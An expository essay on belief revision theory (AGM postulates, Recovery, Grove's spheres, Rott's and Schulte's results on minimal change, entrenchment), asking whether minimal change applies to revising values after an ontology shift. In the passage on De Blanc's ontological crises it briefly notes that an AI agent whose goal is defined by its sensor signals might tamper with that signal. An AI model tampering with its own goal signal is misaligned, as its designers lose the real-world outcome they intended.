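# Minimal change in belief revision and its application to revising values

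## Background: revising beliefs, holding values and changing ontology

Belief revision theory is the study of how an agent, whether a person or a machine, should change its beliefs when it accepts information that conflicts with them. Its best-known guideline is that the agent should change its beliefs no more than it must. New information can also disrupt an agent's values, especially when the things it values turn out not to exist in the form it supposed. It is much less clear whether the same guideline makes sense for values.

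Suppose a naturalist has spent twenty years keeping the spotted frog alive in her valley. Geneticists then discover that the spotted frog is actually two species that look alike, one common across the country and the other confined to a single pond. She could now want both species to survive, or go on wanting there to be spotted frogs in the valley, whichever species they are. She could decide that only the pond species matters, since it might really vanish, or she could lose interest in species and care about the individual animals. None of these is quite her old value, which was about a single species that does not exist. Still, they all seem closer to it than an unrelated value would be. It is natural to think that she should choose the smallest change to her old value that the discovery allows, but it is hard to say which change that is.

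### Quine's web of belief

The modern form of this idea goes back to *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), by the American philosopher W. V. Quine. It describes everything a person believes, from local geography to the laws of logic, as a single fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, some belief has to change, but the experience does not determine which one. Suppose someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street walks down it and sees none. They could drop that belief, keep it and conclude that they were hallucinating, or even, with enough ingenuity, amend a law of logic. Nearly everyone would drop the belief about the houses, and Quine attributed this to our "natural tendency to disturb the total system as little as possible".

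Quine later turned the tendency into a rule, the "maxim of minimum mutilation", now usually called "minimal mutilation". Carlson (2015), in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, traces the wording to 1970 and finds the principle mostly in Quine's discussions of logic. On this view, logic is as open to revision as anything else, but so much depends on it that changing it would upset the whole system. Carlson also points out that people are reluctant to give up reports of observation, for the nearly opposite reason that the system would have no connection to the world without them. An agent can therefore be reluctant to give up a belief for more than one reason.

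Quine valued simplicity as well as conservatism, the preference for small changes. The two can conflict, since a large change sometimes produces a much simpler theory. He also thought that beliefs about what exists are open to revision. He held that physical objects are posits on the same epistemological footing as Homer's gods, and that we do better to believe in physical objects because positing them helps us organise experience better.

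All of this relies on the fabric having an edge, where beliefs meet experience. A set of beliefs that is consistent but wrong about Elm Street will sooner or later conflict with what someone sees there. It is harder to say what would test the naturalist's values. Observing more frogs would not show her that she had picked the wrong repair, at least not in the way that seeing a row of wooden houses shows someone that they were wrong about brick.

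### Belief sets and three ways to change them

Quine's picture is mostly metaphor, and Rott notes in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that Quine never meant to turn it into a formal theory. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson produced one in 1985, and most later work starts from it. Their theory, now called AGM theory, represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set*, a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. Nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi answered that a belief set stands for what someone is *committed* to believing, whether or not they have worked it out.

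*Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the operations with a stock example. A man has caught a bird in a trap and has not yet looked at it closely. He believes that it is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, that Sweden is a European country, that all European swans are white, and that no bird is both black and white. His belief set therefore also contains the sentence "this bird is white".

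He can change it in three ways:

- *Expansion* is adding a sentence and removing nothing. He weighs the bird, finds that it weighs nine kilos, and adds that along with whatever follows from it.
- *Contraction* is giving up a sentence, and whatever else must go so that the rest no longer implies it. If a friend persuades him not to be so sure that the bird is white, he cannot simply delete that sentence. He has to give up at least one of the beliefs that led to it as well, or it will come straight back.
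- *Revision* is accepting a new sentence while giving up enough old ones to stay consistent. He looks, and the bird is black.

In the last case, he can resolve the clash by dropping any one of the five starting beliefs, together with any consequences that would bring the clash back. Dropping all five would also work, but minimal mutilation rules out giving up more than necessary. The maxim does not determine which of the five he should drop. Most people would give up the generalisation about swans long before they doubted that Sweden is in Europe, but logic alone does not require this, so an agent also needs to rank its beliefs by how reluctantly it would give them up.

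The maxim raises an obvious puzzle, because the smallest possible change is no change. Rott replies that change should be minimal only subject to other requirements: the agent must accept the new information, and its belief set must stay consistent and logically closed. Rott also doubts that AGM theory minimises change even under these requirements. Revising values would need comparable requirements. At a minimum, it seems reasonable that the naturalist should accept what the geneticists found and end up with values that can guide her in the world as they describe it.

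### The theory's beginnings in law

Part of AGM theory began with legal codes, as Carnota and Rodríguez recount in *Carlos Alchourrón y la inteligencia artificial* (2006). In the late 1960s the logician Makinson, on holiday in Argentina, gave a talk on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Afterwards he met Alchourrón, who worked on the philosophy of law and was puzzled by derogation, the repeal of a norm. If the unwanted norm follows from others in the code, a legislature cannot remove it just by striking it out. It must also remove something else, and there may be several ways of choosing what. Makinson's first response was that this was an unfortunate fact of life and that logic could not decide between the possibilities.

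Maranhão and colleagues give an example of the problem. A code contains the rule that Brasilia is the capital of Brazil and the rule that the federal administration must sit in the capital. The legislature then enacts that the administration must sit in Rio de Janeiro. Neither old rule contradicts the new one by itself, but together they do. A judge could drop only the rule that the administration must sit in the capital, which might disrupt a budget that pays the capital for housing the federal offices. The judge could instead drop only the rule that Brasilia is the capital, or drop both rules and leave the country with no defined capital.

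Alchourrón and Makinson came to think that logic could still describe the whole family of acceptable repeals, and that ranking the norms could then narrow the choice. Their first paper on this, in 1981, was about a judge applying a code. While it was being published, they realised that the method diddepend on the sentences being norms, and their second paper, in 1982, generalised derogation to contraction. Meanwhile Gärdenfors, who edited the journal to which they sent the second paper, had been drawing up postulates, general conditions that any rational change of belief should satisfy, as part of his work on conditional sentences. The three men's joint paper of 1985 showed that the two approaches were connected. The constructions in AGM theory were therefore applied to norms before they were applied to beliefs, although the postulates came from the study of belief.

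This history gives some reason to expect that the methods of belief revision do not require their subject matter to be true or false. It is limited evidence, though, because a legal code is a set of sentences with consequences and contradictions much like those of a belief set, and a person's preferences do not obviously have that form.

Law also offers a close parallel to the naturalist's problem. Maranhão and colleagues distinguish *regulative* rules, which demand, forbid or permit something, from *constitutive* rules, which settle what counts as what. A 1994 treaty classed software as literary work. This change in classification altered what the law required, because the existing rules protecting literary works now covered programs. Some of the results were unwelcome, such as an author's right to regret a work and withdraw it from distribution. Several countries then cut back those rights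 for software. Brazil kept only the right to be credited as the author and the right to oppose alterations that might harm the author's reputation.

### Preferences and utility functions

A *preference ordering* ranks alternatives from better to worse. It is *complete* if, for every pair of alternatives, the agent either strictly prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many real orderings are incomplete. Few people, for example, have a settled view about every pair of films on a streaming service, and it is not obvious that they should. An ordering is *transitive* if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

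Transitivity constrains preferences somewhat as consistency constrains beliefs. Suppose a woman prefers the hills to the sea and the sea to the city, and therefore the hills to the city. She then comes to prefer the city to the hills. If she changes nothing else, her preferences form a cycle, so she must also give up either her preference for the hills over the sea or her preference for the sea over the city. As in the swan example, neither change is plainly smaller than the other.

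A *utility function* assigns a number to each alternative to represent how strongly the agent prefers it. Decision theorists usually infer these strengths from choices between gambles. Suppose someone assigns 0 to a weekend at home, 6 to one in the hills and 10 to one by the sea. They would choose the hills for certain over a coin toss between home and the sea, because 6 is more than 5, the average of 0 and 10. Now multiply each number by 1.8 and add 32. The utilities become 32, 42.8 and 50, and the hills are still better than the coin toss, which averages 41. If *u* represents someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit. This makes changes in value hard to measure, since "her utility for the hills fell by three" means nothing without a fixed scale.

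Many preferences depend on beliefs. Suppose the naturalist, before the geneticists arrive, assigns utility 1 to the spotted frog's survival and 0 to its extinction. The expected utility of anything she does for the frog is then the frog's chance of survival if she does it. She thinks herons are the main threat, and puts the chance at 0.8 if she fences the pond and 0.6 if she makes visitors wash their boots, so she prefers the fence. Then she learns that the real threat is a fungus that visitors carry in, and her estimates become 0.5 and 0.9. Her preference between the two acts has reversed, but the utilities she assigns to survival and extinction are unchanged. Only a change in what she prefers for its own sake, such as the frog's survival over its extinction, counts as a change of value here.

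### When the ontology changes

The discovery of the two species does not fit clearly on either side of that distinction. It is information, like the news about the fungus, but the naturalist cannot take it into account by changing her probabilities and keeping her values the same, because the discovery replaces the outcomes to which she assigned 1 and 0.

An *ontology* here is the set of objects, properties and states an agent uses to describe the world. An *ontology shift* replaces one ontology with another, for instance when one kind of thing turns out to be two, or none. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, set out the problem this creates for machines. For example, an agent's designers might teach it classical physics and give it the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If they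 then replace its physics with quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not include them at all. The agent's utility function is then undefined on the states it now recognises, and it cannot plan until it has somehow translated the old function into the new terms. De Blanc notes that humans face such crises too.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal entirely by what reaches the agent's sensors, since that part of its ontology stays fixed. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about the outside world, and a signal is only a proxy for it that the agent might tamper with. The naturalist would presumably agree, since she wants there to be frogs rather than the experience of seeing them.

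Her case is simple enough to write out. In her old ontology there were two outcomes, survival and extinction. Now there are four, and the repairs she might consider assign them different utilities:

| What she now wants | Both survive | Only the pond species survives | Only the common species survives | Neither survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both species to survive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spotted frogs of either sort | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
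| Each species, counting for half | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| The pond species to survive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows keep the 1 and the 0 in the two cases that her old terms clearly covered, so they satisfy minimal change equally well if it means keeping those numbers. Asking what she wanted all along does not help much either, because the answer depends on how she worded her goal. If she had written "there are spotted frogs in the valley", the second row would look like no change at all. The first row would fit better if she had written "the valley does not lose its species of spotted frog", yet before the discovery she would have taken the two sentences to describe the same outcome.

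Applying minimal change to values therefore raises the question of whether the formal theory transfers, since Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson built it for sets of sentences and a preference ordering is a relation between alternatives. It is also unclear what counts as a small change to a value. One could measure a change by how many comparisons the agent reverses, how far the utilities move on some agreed scale, or how differently the agent goes on to act, and these measures can rank the same changes differently.

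The remaining question is why small changes should be better. For beliefs, a partial answer is that old beliefs hold information that was often hard to get, and experience can correct the ones that are wrong. An old value, however, may partly just reflect how its holder used to divide up the world. The naturalist treated two species as one because she could not tell them apart. Now that she can, it is not clear why her past inability should give her any reason to mind less about losing one of them.

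## Minimal change in the AGM theory

Suppose a woman believes that the bakery is open and that the buses are running, and then learns that the bakery is closed. She would presumably go on believing that the buses are running, since the news seems to have nothing to do with them. This looks like a simple case of minimal change, which AGM theory ought to explain, but it is surprisingly hard to find anything in the theory that requires her to keep her belief about the buses. A recent survey, *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), still describes revision as a balance between keeping old beliefs and staying consistent.

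### Contraction, step by step

Let *p* stand for "the bakery is open", *q* for "the buses are running", and *K* for her belief set. There are four possibilities: both sentences are true, only *p* is, only *q* is, or neither is. If we count sentences that are true in the same possibilities as one proposition, *p* and *q* give 2⁴ = 16 propositions. She believes the eight that are true when both *p* and *q* are true.

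To contract *K* by *p*, AGM theory begins with the *remainders*, the largest subsets of *K* that do not imply *p*. Putting anything else from *K* back into a remainder would make it imply *p* again. In this case there are two:

- The consequences of *q*. She is still sure about the buses and has no view about the bakery.
- The consequences of "*p* if and only if *q*". She already believed this, since anyone who thinks that two sentences are both true must also think that they have the same truth value. If she keeps it, she has to give up *q* as well, or *q* would bring *p* back.

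A *selection function* then picks the remainders most worth keeping. The contracted belief set, *K* ÷ *p*, contains whatever the selected remainders have in common. If the function picks both of hers, she keeps only "if *p*, then *q*" and the truths of logic. This is called *partial meet contraction* because it takes the meet, or overlap, of some of the remainders.

*Maxichoice* contraction, at one extreme, always picks a single remainder. It gives up as little as possible, but if the woman uses it when she learns something that contradicts her beliefs, she ends up with an opinion about everything. Suppose she believes that the bakery is open and has no idea whether it will rain tomorrow. She is then committed to both "the bakery is open or it will rain" and "the bakery is open or it will not rain". Together these imply that the bakery is open, so to give up that belief she has to drop one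 of them, but a remainder always keeps the other. If she keeps the first and then learns that the bakery is closed, she will conclude that it is going to rain. The same thing happens with every other question she had left open. Alchourrón and Makinson proved this in 1982, and it is the main reason why belief revision theorists do not simply minimise losses.

At the other extreme, *full meet* contraction always picks all the remainders. The woman then keeps only "if the bakery is open, the buses are running", which adds nothing once she learns that the bakery is closed, so she is left with just the news and its consequences. Rott calls a revision like this *amnesic*.

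Partial meet contraction can avoid both extremes by selecting some remainders and not others, but it does not determine which ones. The paper *Belief Revision* notes that the orderings that theorists use to select them may be fixed by logic, but "could also be taken to reflect personal preferences".

### The postulates and the Levi identity

The selection function gives a procedure for contraction, whereas Gärdenfors's postulates describe only the results. In the six basic postulates, Cn(*X*) is the set of all logical consequences of *X*, so Cn(∅) contains only the truths of logic. *K* + *p* is the expansion of *K* by *p*, defined as Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}).

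| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ÷ *p* = Cn(*K* ÷ *p*) | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | If *p* ∉ Cn(∅), then *p* ∉ *K* ÷ *p* | The agent gives up *p*, unless it is a truth of logic |
| Inclusion | *K* ÷ *p* ⊆ *K* | The agent acquires no new beliefs |
| Vacuity | If *p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ÷ *p* = *K* | If the agent did not believe *p*, nothing changes |
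| Extensionality | If *p* ↔ *q* ∈ Cn(∅), then *K* ÷ *p* = *K* ÷ *q* | Logically equivalent sentences get the same treatment |
| Recovery | *K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p* | Putting *p* back restores every old belief |

The central theorem of the 1985 paper is that an operation satisfies all six postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction.

Contraction becomes revision through the *Levi identity*, named after Isaac Levi:

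*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

To accept *p*, the agent first gives up ¬*p* and then adds *p*. The bakery news is ¬*p*, so the woman contracts by *p* and then adds ¬*p*. If her contraction kept *q*, she now believes that the bakery is closed and the buses are running. If it kept "*p* if and only if *q*", she concludes that the buses have stopped too. If she used full meet contraction, she has no view about the buses.

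Revision has six basic postulates of its own. Four of them require *K* ∗ *p* to contain all its logical consequences, to contain *p*, to be consistent if *p* is, and to be the same for logically equivalent inputs. The remaining two, again called Inclusion and Vacuity, require *K* ∗ *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* in every case, and *K* ∗ *p* = *K* + *p* if *K* does not contain ¬*p*. Together, these two mean that an agent should simply add news that is consistent with what she already believes. When the news contradicts her beliefs, she has to choose what to give up, and neither postulate constrains that choice. Vacuity does not apply, and Inclusion rules nothing out because *K* + *p* is then inconsistent and contains every sentence in the language.

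### Recovery and Cleopatra's children

Recovery is the contraction postulate that comes closest to requiring minimal change. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016) traces it to Gärdenfors's 1982 idea that someone who gives up a belief and then takes it back should also regain any other beliefs they lost in giving it up. This is plausible in simple cases. If you stop believing that you have a dollar in your pocket and then find it there, you seem to end up with the same beliefs you started with.

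The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Recovery. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then points out that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later the reader learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery now requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel. This happens because Recovery has the reader keep believing "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter", which the reader has no reason to believe once the book turns out to be a novel.

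*Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) suggests that the objection may depend on treating contraction as an actual change of mind in response to some input, and defends another reading on which Recovery is natural. Others have tried to do without the postulate, but it is difficult to replace. One principle that seems weaker lets an agent drop a belief only if it helps to imply the sentence she is giving up, but for belief sets this principle entails Recovery. The best-known alternative, *severe withdrawal*, avoids Recovery but makes unrelated beliefs interfere with each other. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal rules out at least one of these changes. The encyclopedia's July 2026 revision still lists a plausible contraction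 of belief sets without Recovery as an open problem.

Recovery is also too weak to guarantee minimal change. Full meet contraction satisfies it. For example, the woman who kept only "if the bakery is open, the buses are running" regains her belief that the buses are running when she adds that the bakery is open. Schulte (2002), in *Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence*, explains that the postulate makes no difference to revision. Whenever the Levi identity produces a revision from some contraction, it can produce the same revision from one that satisfies Recovery.

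### Grove's spheres

If the postulates do not express minimal change, the idea of closeness might. In 1988 Adam Grove gave AGM theory a geometrical form based on *possible worlds*, complete descriptions of how things might be. A belief set corresponds to the set of worlds in which everything in it is true, so the more an agent believes, the fewer worlds she leaves open. Grove surrounded these worlds with larger and larger spheres. The further out a world first appears, the less plausible the agent finds it. When she accepts some news, she finds the smallest sphere containing any worlds in which the news is true, and believes whatever is true in all of those worlds within that sphere.

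In the bakery example, the innermost sphere contains just the world where the bakery is open and the buses are running. The news is true in two worlds, one with buses and one without. If the world with buses is closer, she still believes the buses are running, as we expected. But if she knows that the bakery and the buses both shut down on public holidays and rarely otherwise, the world without buses should be closer, and she should conclude that the buses aren't running. If both worlds first appear in the same sphere, she has to treat both as possible, and her revision is amnesic.

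Schulte illustrates one way of drawing the spheres, by counting the basic sentences two worlds disagree about. The world with buses differs from the original world only on *p*, while the world without buses differs on *p* and *q*, so this method gives the expected answer. But it relies on a particular choice of basic sentences, and Grove's theorem doesn't favour it. The theorem covers the six basic postulates for revision and two supplementary ones. Together, the supplementary postulates require that revising by "*p* and *q*" gives the same result as revising by *p* and then adding *q*, as long as *q* is consistent with the result of the first step. A revision satisfies all eight postulates if and only if some system of spheres produces it. AGM theory allows any such system, so it permits all three of the woman's possible revisions.

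### Rott's first observation

One might still hope to compare the three revisions directly, by looking at which beliefs each one changes. The woman started with 8 of the 16 propositions, and it is easy to count how many she loses and gains:

| What she believes after the news | Old beliefs lost | New beliefs gained | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery is closed and the buses are running | 4 | 4 | 8 |
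| The bakery is closed and the buses are not running | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The bakery is closed (no view about the buses) | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Each of the three results differs from her old belief set on exactly eight propositions. The set of eight is different each time, so none of the three sets contains another.

Rott proves that the last part is true in general (Observation 1). Suppose an agent with consistent beliefs learns something that contradicts them. A *candidate revision* is any consistent set of sentences that contains the new information and everything that follows logically from the set. For any two different candidates, the sentences on which one differs from the old belief set never include all those on which the other differs.

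The proof is short. Let the news be *a*, so that the old belief set contains ¬*a*. If two candidates are different, at least one of them contains some sentence *b* that the other lacks. Call the one with *b* the richer candidate, and consider two sentences:

- "Not *a*, or *b*" was an old belief, because it follows from ¬*a*. The richer candidate keeps it, because it follows from *b*. The other candidate must lose it, since together with *a* it would imply *b*.
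- "*a* and *b*" was not an old belief, because it contradicts ¬*a*. The richer candidate gains it, but the other does not.

Each candidate therefore changes the old beliefs in a way the other does not. If the woman keeps her belief that the buses are running, she also keeps "the bakery is open or the buses are running", which she would lose by becoming undecided about the buses. But she gains the belief "the bakery is closed and the buses are running", which she would not gain by becoming undecided.

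Counting the differences does not help either. It gives a three-way tie in this case, and in others it favours amnesia. Suppose we add a third basic sentence, about rain, on which the woman has no view before or after the news. There are now 256 propositions. If she goes on believing in the buses, she loses 48 beliefs and gains 48, a difference of 96. If she becomes undecided about the buses, she loses 60 and gains 12, a difference of 72.

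Every candidate revision is therefore minimal by Rott's standard. The advice to change as little as possible could mean that the agent may adopt any of them or, more cautiously, that she should believe only what they all have in common, which is just the news and its consequences. Neither reading gives the obvious answer about the buses.

### Attempts to rescue minimal change

Rott considers several ways to defend the idea that AGM theory is about minimal change. One is to look at contractions instead of revisions. Contraction only removes beliefs, so a contraction that keeps everything another one keeps, and more, is clearly a smaller change. Perhaps the smallest revision is the one that starts from the smallest contraction. Rott replies that a smaller contraction also leads to more new beliefs once the agent adds the news, and that we have no justification for ignoring them. "The bakery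 is closed and the buses are running" seems hardly a new belief, since it just combines the news with something the woman already thought. But discounting it for that reason treats some beliefs as more basic than others, and belief sets do not include that distinction.

A different defence appeals to theorems like Grove's, which seem to show that every AGM revision minimises distance. Rott doubts that the theorems can support such a strong conclusion. The postulates do not protect any particular old beliefs when the news contradicts them, so a theorem that merely restates the postulates cannot do so either. The ordering of worlds might also be just a technical device. We could reverse it and describe the same agent as moving to the *farthest* worlds where the news is true. Finally, the theory allows amnesic revisions because it requires agents to treat equally ranked worlds alike, even if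 this means losing more beliefs.

One could also blame the trouble on the way AGM theory represents agents. If the ordering of worlds is part of an agent's state of mind, we can ask her to change the ordering as little as possible, which gives a definite rule. She moves the most plausible worlds in which the news is true to the front and leaves the order of the others unchanged. Rott objects that this rule behaves badly over a series of revisions. In an example from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, an agent with no opinions learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and then that Fred is not a bird. She ends up with no view about whether Fred is red, although nothing she learned cast doubt on it. In another case, an agent believes that Barney is either French or Flemish. She learns that he is not French, then that he is not Flemish, and concludes that he is French. An agent who follows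 the rule accepts each piece of news but gives it so little weight that the next piece can easily overturn it.

Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, examine what an agent who follows this rule can learn. One of their cases has three possibilities, which we can think of as faults in a car: only the headlights are broken, only the horn is, or both are. A mechanic considers it least likely that both are broken, and can observe only failures. Suppose both are broken. When the headlights fail, the mechanic concludes that only the headlights are broken. When the horn fails, the mechanic concludes that only the horn is. The mechanic can keep switching for ever, because the rule never makes the third possibility the most plausible. Ranking it higher at the start does not help, since the mechanic would then be unable to tell when only one part was broken.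 A less conservative mechanic, who permanently ruled out whatever the observations contradicted, would get the right answer after seeing both failures.

Baccini and colleagues prove, however, that the rule can succeed whenever each possibility has a finite set of observations that would conclusively identify it. It can also succeed if there are finitely many possibilities and the agent can observe that something is false as well as that it is true. The rule would work for the mechanic if a working horn counted as an observation. Changing the ordering as little as possible is therefore a coherent policy, but an agent who follows it can forget things she needed to remember.

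The last defence is that only true beliefs are worth keeping, so an agent should minimise the loss of those. Rott shows that this brings back the problem with maxichoice: a revision that contradicts old beliefs loses as few truths as possible only if it leaves the agent with an opinion about everything. He adds that even a revision from error to truth loses some true beliefs. Suppose the woman wrongly believes that the bakery is open, and it is raining, though she has no view about the weather. Her belief that the bakery is open or it is raining is true, but she loses it when she learns that the bakery is closed.

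### Schulte's Pareto-minimal revision

Rott's result leaves open whether minimal change rules out anything. Schulte (2001), in *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, treats this as a problem about minimizing two kinds of change, *retracting* old beliefs and *adding* new ones. Avoiding one often means accepting more of the other. In his example, a cognitive scientist believes only that if SOAR, a particular AI system, is not intelligent, then no machine is. She then learns that SOAR is not intelligent. If she retracts nothing, she has to add the belief that there are no intelligent machines. She can avoid adding this belief only by retracting her original one.

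Economists call an outcome *Pareto-optimal* if no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. Similarly, Schulte calls a revision *Pareto-minimal* if no other way of accepting the news retracts less without adding more, or adds less without retracting more. He proves that a revision of *K* by *p* has this property if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *K* ∗ *p* contains *p*.
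- *K* ∗ *p* ⊆ *K* + *p*, so the agent adds nothing that does not follow from her old beliefs and the news together.
- If *K* already contains *p*, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K*.

These conditions are weaker than the AGM postulates. If the news contradicts the agent's beliefs, they allow any belief set that contains the news, which agrees with Rott's observation. If the news is consistent with her beliefs but not already among them, they allow her to keep all her old beliefs, some of them, or only those that follow from the news. AGM theory requires her to keep them all. So minimal change, in Schulte's sense, does not explain this requirement, which he calls *preservation*. He suggests that preservation may be a principle of rational belief in general.

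Preservation is not obviously correct either. Schulte imagines someone playing a repeated game against an opponent who never cooperates. The player believes that if she keeps cooperating, the opponent will eventually cooperate too. No finite number of refusals contradicts this, so preservation requires her to keep believing it for ever. Pearson (2025), in *Belief revision revised*, attacks the related principle that if learning *e* would make your belief in *p* unjustified, and so would learning not-*e*, then you are not justified in believing *p* now. AGM theory implies something like this, because at least one of *e* and not-*e* is consistent with your beliefs, and preservation requires you to keep *p* when you learn that one. Pearson offers a counterexample and concludes that the theory is false.

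Schulte also shows that the conflict between retractions and additions disappears if we represent the agent by a *belief base*, which lists only her basic beliefs and leaves out whatever merely follows from them. Suppose the woman has seen the bakery's lights on and a bus go past, so that her base is *p* and *q*. When she learns that the bakery is closed, the smallest consistent change to her base is to replace *p* with ¬*p* and keep *q*, which is the answer we wanted. Now suppose instead that she has only seen the lights, and inferred that the buses are running from her belief that the bakery is open exactly when they are. Her base is then *p* and "*p* if and only if *q*", and the smallest change to it makes her conclude that the buses are not running. In both cases she starts with the same belief set and seems to revise her beliefs sensibly, but which change is minimal depends on which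 beliefs were basic.

### Minimal relative to what?

AGM revision is still minimal in one sense. As Schulte explains, an agent can revise her beliefs in Grove's way without changing how she ranks the worlds that are compatible with the news. If she found a world with buses more plausible than one without, and the news rules out neither, she can still rank them in that order. Bayesian updating similarly preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two worlds that the evidence does not rule out.

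This change is minimal only relative to an ordering, which the theory requires but does not supply. Almeida and Casals note that the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain the ordering from users, data or experts. When we say that the woman should obviously keep her belief about the buses, we are relying on what we know about bakeries and buses. If both shut on public holidays, we might say the opposite. Rott claims that AGM theory is not built on conservatism, but he does not conclude that agents should not be conservative.

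The naturalist would likewise need some ordering of the possible repairs to her old value before minimal change could tell her which to choose.

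## Entrenchment of beliefs and of values

In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed that an agent should rank her beliefs by *entrenchment*, or how reluctantly she would give them up. The woman who hears that the bakery is closed could use this ranking to decide whether to keep her belief about the buses. The rules for ranking beliefs are well understood, but it is less clear where the ranking comes from. For values, both the rules and the source of the ranking raise problems.

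### The five postulates

Let *p* ≤ *q* mean that *p* is at most as entrenched as *q*, and *p* < *q* that *p* is less entrenched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions that Gärdenfors placed on the ordering:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If *p* ≤ *q* and *q* ≤ *r*, then *p* ≤ *r* | Comparisons carry over from one pair to the next |
| Dominance | If *p* implies *q*, then *p* ≤ *q* | A belief is at most as entrenched as anything it implies |
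| Conjunctiveness | *p* ≤ (*p* & *q*) or *q* ≤ (*p* & *q*) | "*p* and *q*" is at least as entrenched as one of its parts |
| Minimality | If *K* is consistent, then *p* ∉ *K* if and only if *p* ≤ *q* for all *q* | The least entrenched sentences are the ones the agent does not believe |
| Maximality | If *q* ≤ *p* for all *q*, then *p* ∈ Cn(∅) | Only truths of logic are the most entrenched of all |

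Dominance protects the sentences that say less. In *Rational Belief Revision*, Doyle (1991) explains that this follows from the way belief sets work, because an agent who gives up a consequence must also give up whatever implied it, but she can give up the stronger sentence and keep the weaker one. Conjunctiveness has a similar basis, because nobody can give up "*p* and *q*" without giving up *p* or *q*. The first three postulates together imply that the ordering is complete, so the agent can compare any two sentences.

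A further rule defines contraction in terms of the ordering. When the agent gives up *p*, she keeps another belief *q* if and only if *p* < (*p* or *q*), unless *p* is a truth of logic, in which case she keeps everything. The simpler rule of keeping *q* whenever *p* < *q* produces severe withdrawal, the operation that would not let a scholar keep her beliefs about her car and about Shakespeare separate.

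The "or" is there because of Recovery. Let *p* again be "the bakery is open" and *q* "the buses are running". Then *q* is equivalent to the conjunction of "if *p*, then *q*" and "*p* or *q*". Recovery guarantees that the woman keeps the first when she gives up *p*, so she keeps *q* exactly when she keeps the second. Since *p* is equivalent to the conjunction of *p* and "*p* or *q*", giving up *p* means giving up that conjunction, and "*p* or *q*" survives only if it is more entrenched than *p*.

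In Grove's picture, a belief is more entrenched the further out the nearest world where it is false. "The bakery is open" is false in the world with buses and no bakery, and in the world with neither. "The bakery is open or the buses are running" is false only in the world with neither. If the world with buses is closer than the world with neither, the second sentence is more entrenched than the first, and the woman keeps her belief about the buses. Otherwise the two sentences are equally entrenched, and she gives up that belief.

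The contractions produced by entrenchment orderings are exactly the partial meet contractions in which a single transitive ranking of remainders determines what the selection function picks. One can also recover the ordering from the contractions. Leaving aside truths of logic, *p* ≤ *q* holds just when an agent who had to give up "*p* and *q*" would give up *p*. Rott therefore describes entrenchment as comparative retractability, and compares it to the revealed preferences that economists infer from people's choices. The equivalence shows that anyone who gives up beliefs in this orderly way behaves as though she had an entrenchment ordering, but not that the ordering guided her. If calling one belief more entrenched than another only means that she would keep it over the other, entrenchment cannot also explain why she should.

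### Where the ordering comes from

Gärdenfors offered an independent source of entrenchment. He held that an agent should first give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and the least overall informational value, and that a belief is more entrenched if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation. An agent would then generally give up beliefs about single facts before beliefs about laws of nature. If "all European swans are white" were such a law, the man with the black bird should doubt that his bird came from Sweden before he doubts the law.

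Dominance prevents informational value from determining the whole entrenchment ordering. The generalisation about swans implies "if this bird is a European swan, it is white", so it can be at most as entrenched as that sentence, even though it carries far more information. A law can still be more entrenched than a fact it does not imply, such as where the bird came from.

Doyle points out that the reasons for keeping beliefs are economic rather than logical. Logic requires consistent beliefs and sound inferences, and an agent could meet both requirements while discarding most of what she knows. She keeps beliefs because they are useful in acting and take effort to acquire. Some may even be worth losing. Winston Smith, in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be safer if he did not know certain facts about his world. On this view, an entrenchment ordering of beliefs already depends on what the agent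 wants.

### When the less entrenched belief survives

Belief revision theorists often summarise the theory by saying that an agent should give up her least entrenched beliefs. Rott proves that this is wrong, at least for a pair of beliefs that conflict with the news (Observation 2). To put his example in terms of the bakery, suppose the woman ranks the four possibilities like this, from most to least plausible:

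1. The bakery is open and the buses are running.
2. The bakery is open and the buses are not running.
3. The bakery is closed and the buses are running.
4. The bakery is closed and the buses are not running.

Her belief that the buses are running is false in possibility 2. Her belief that the bakery is open if the buses are running is first false in possibility 3, so it is more entrenched. Together the two beliefs imply that the bakery is open, so when she learns that it is closed, she has to drop at least one of them. The most plausible possibility left is the third, in which the buses are running, so she keeps the less entrenched belief and drops the more entrenched one.

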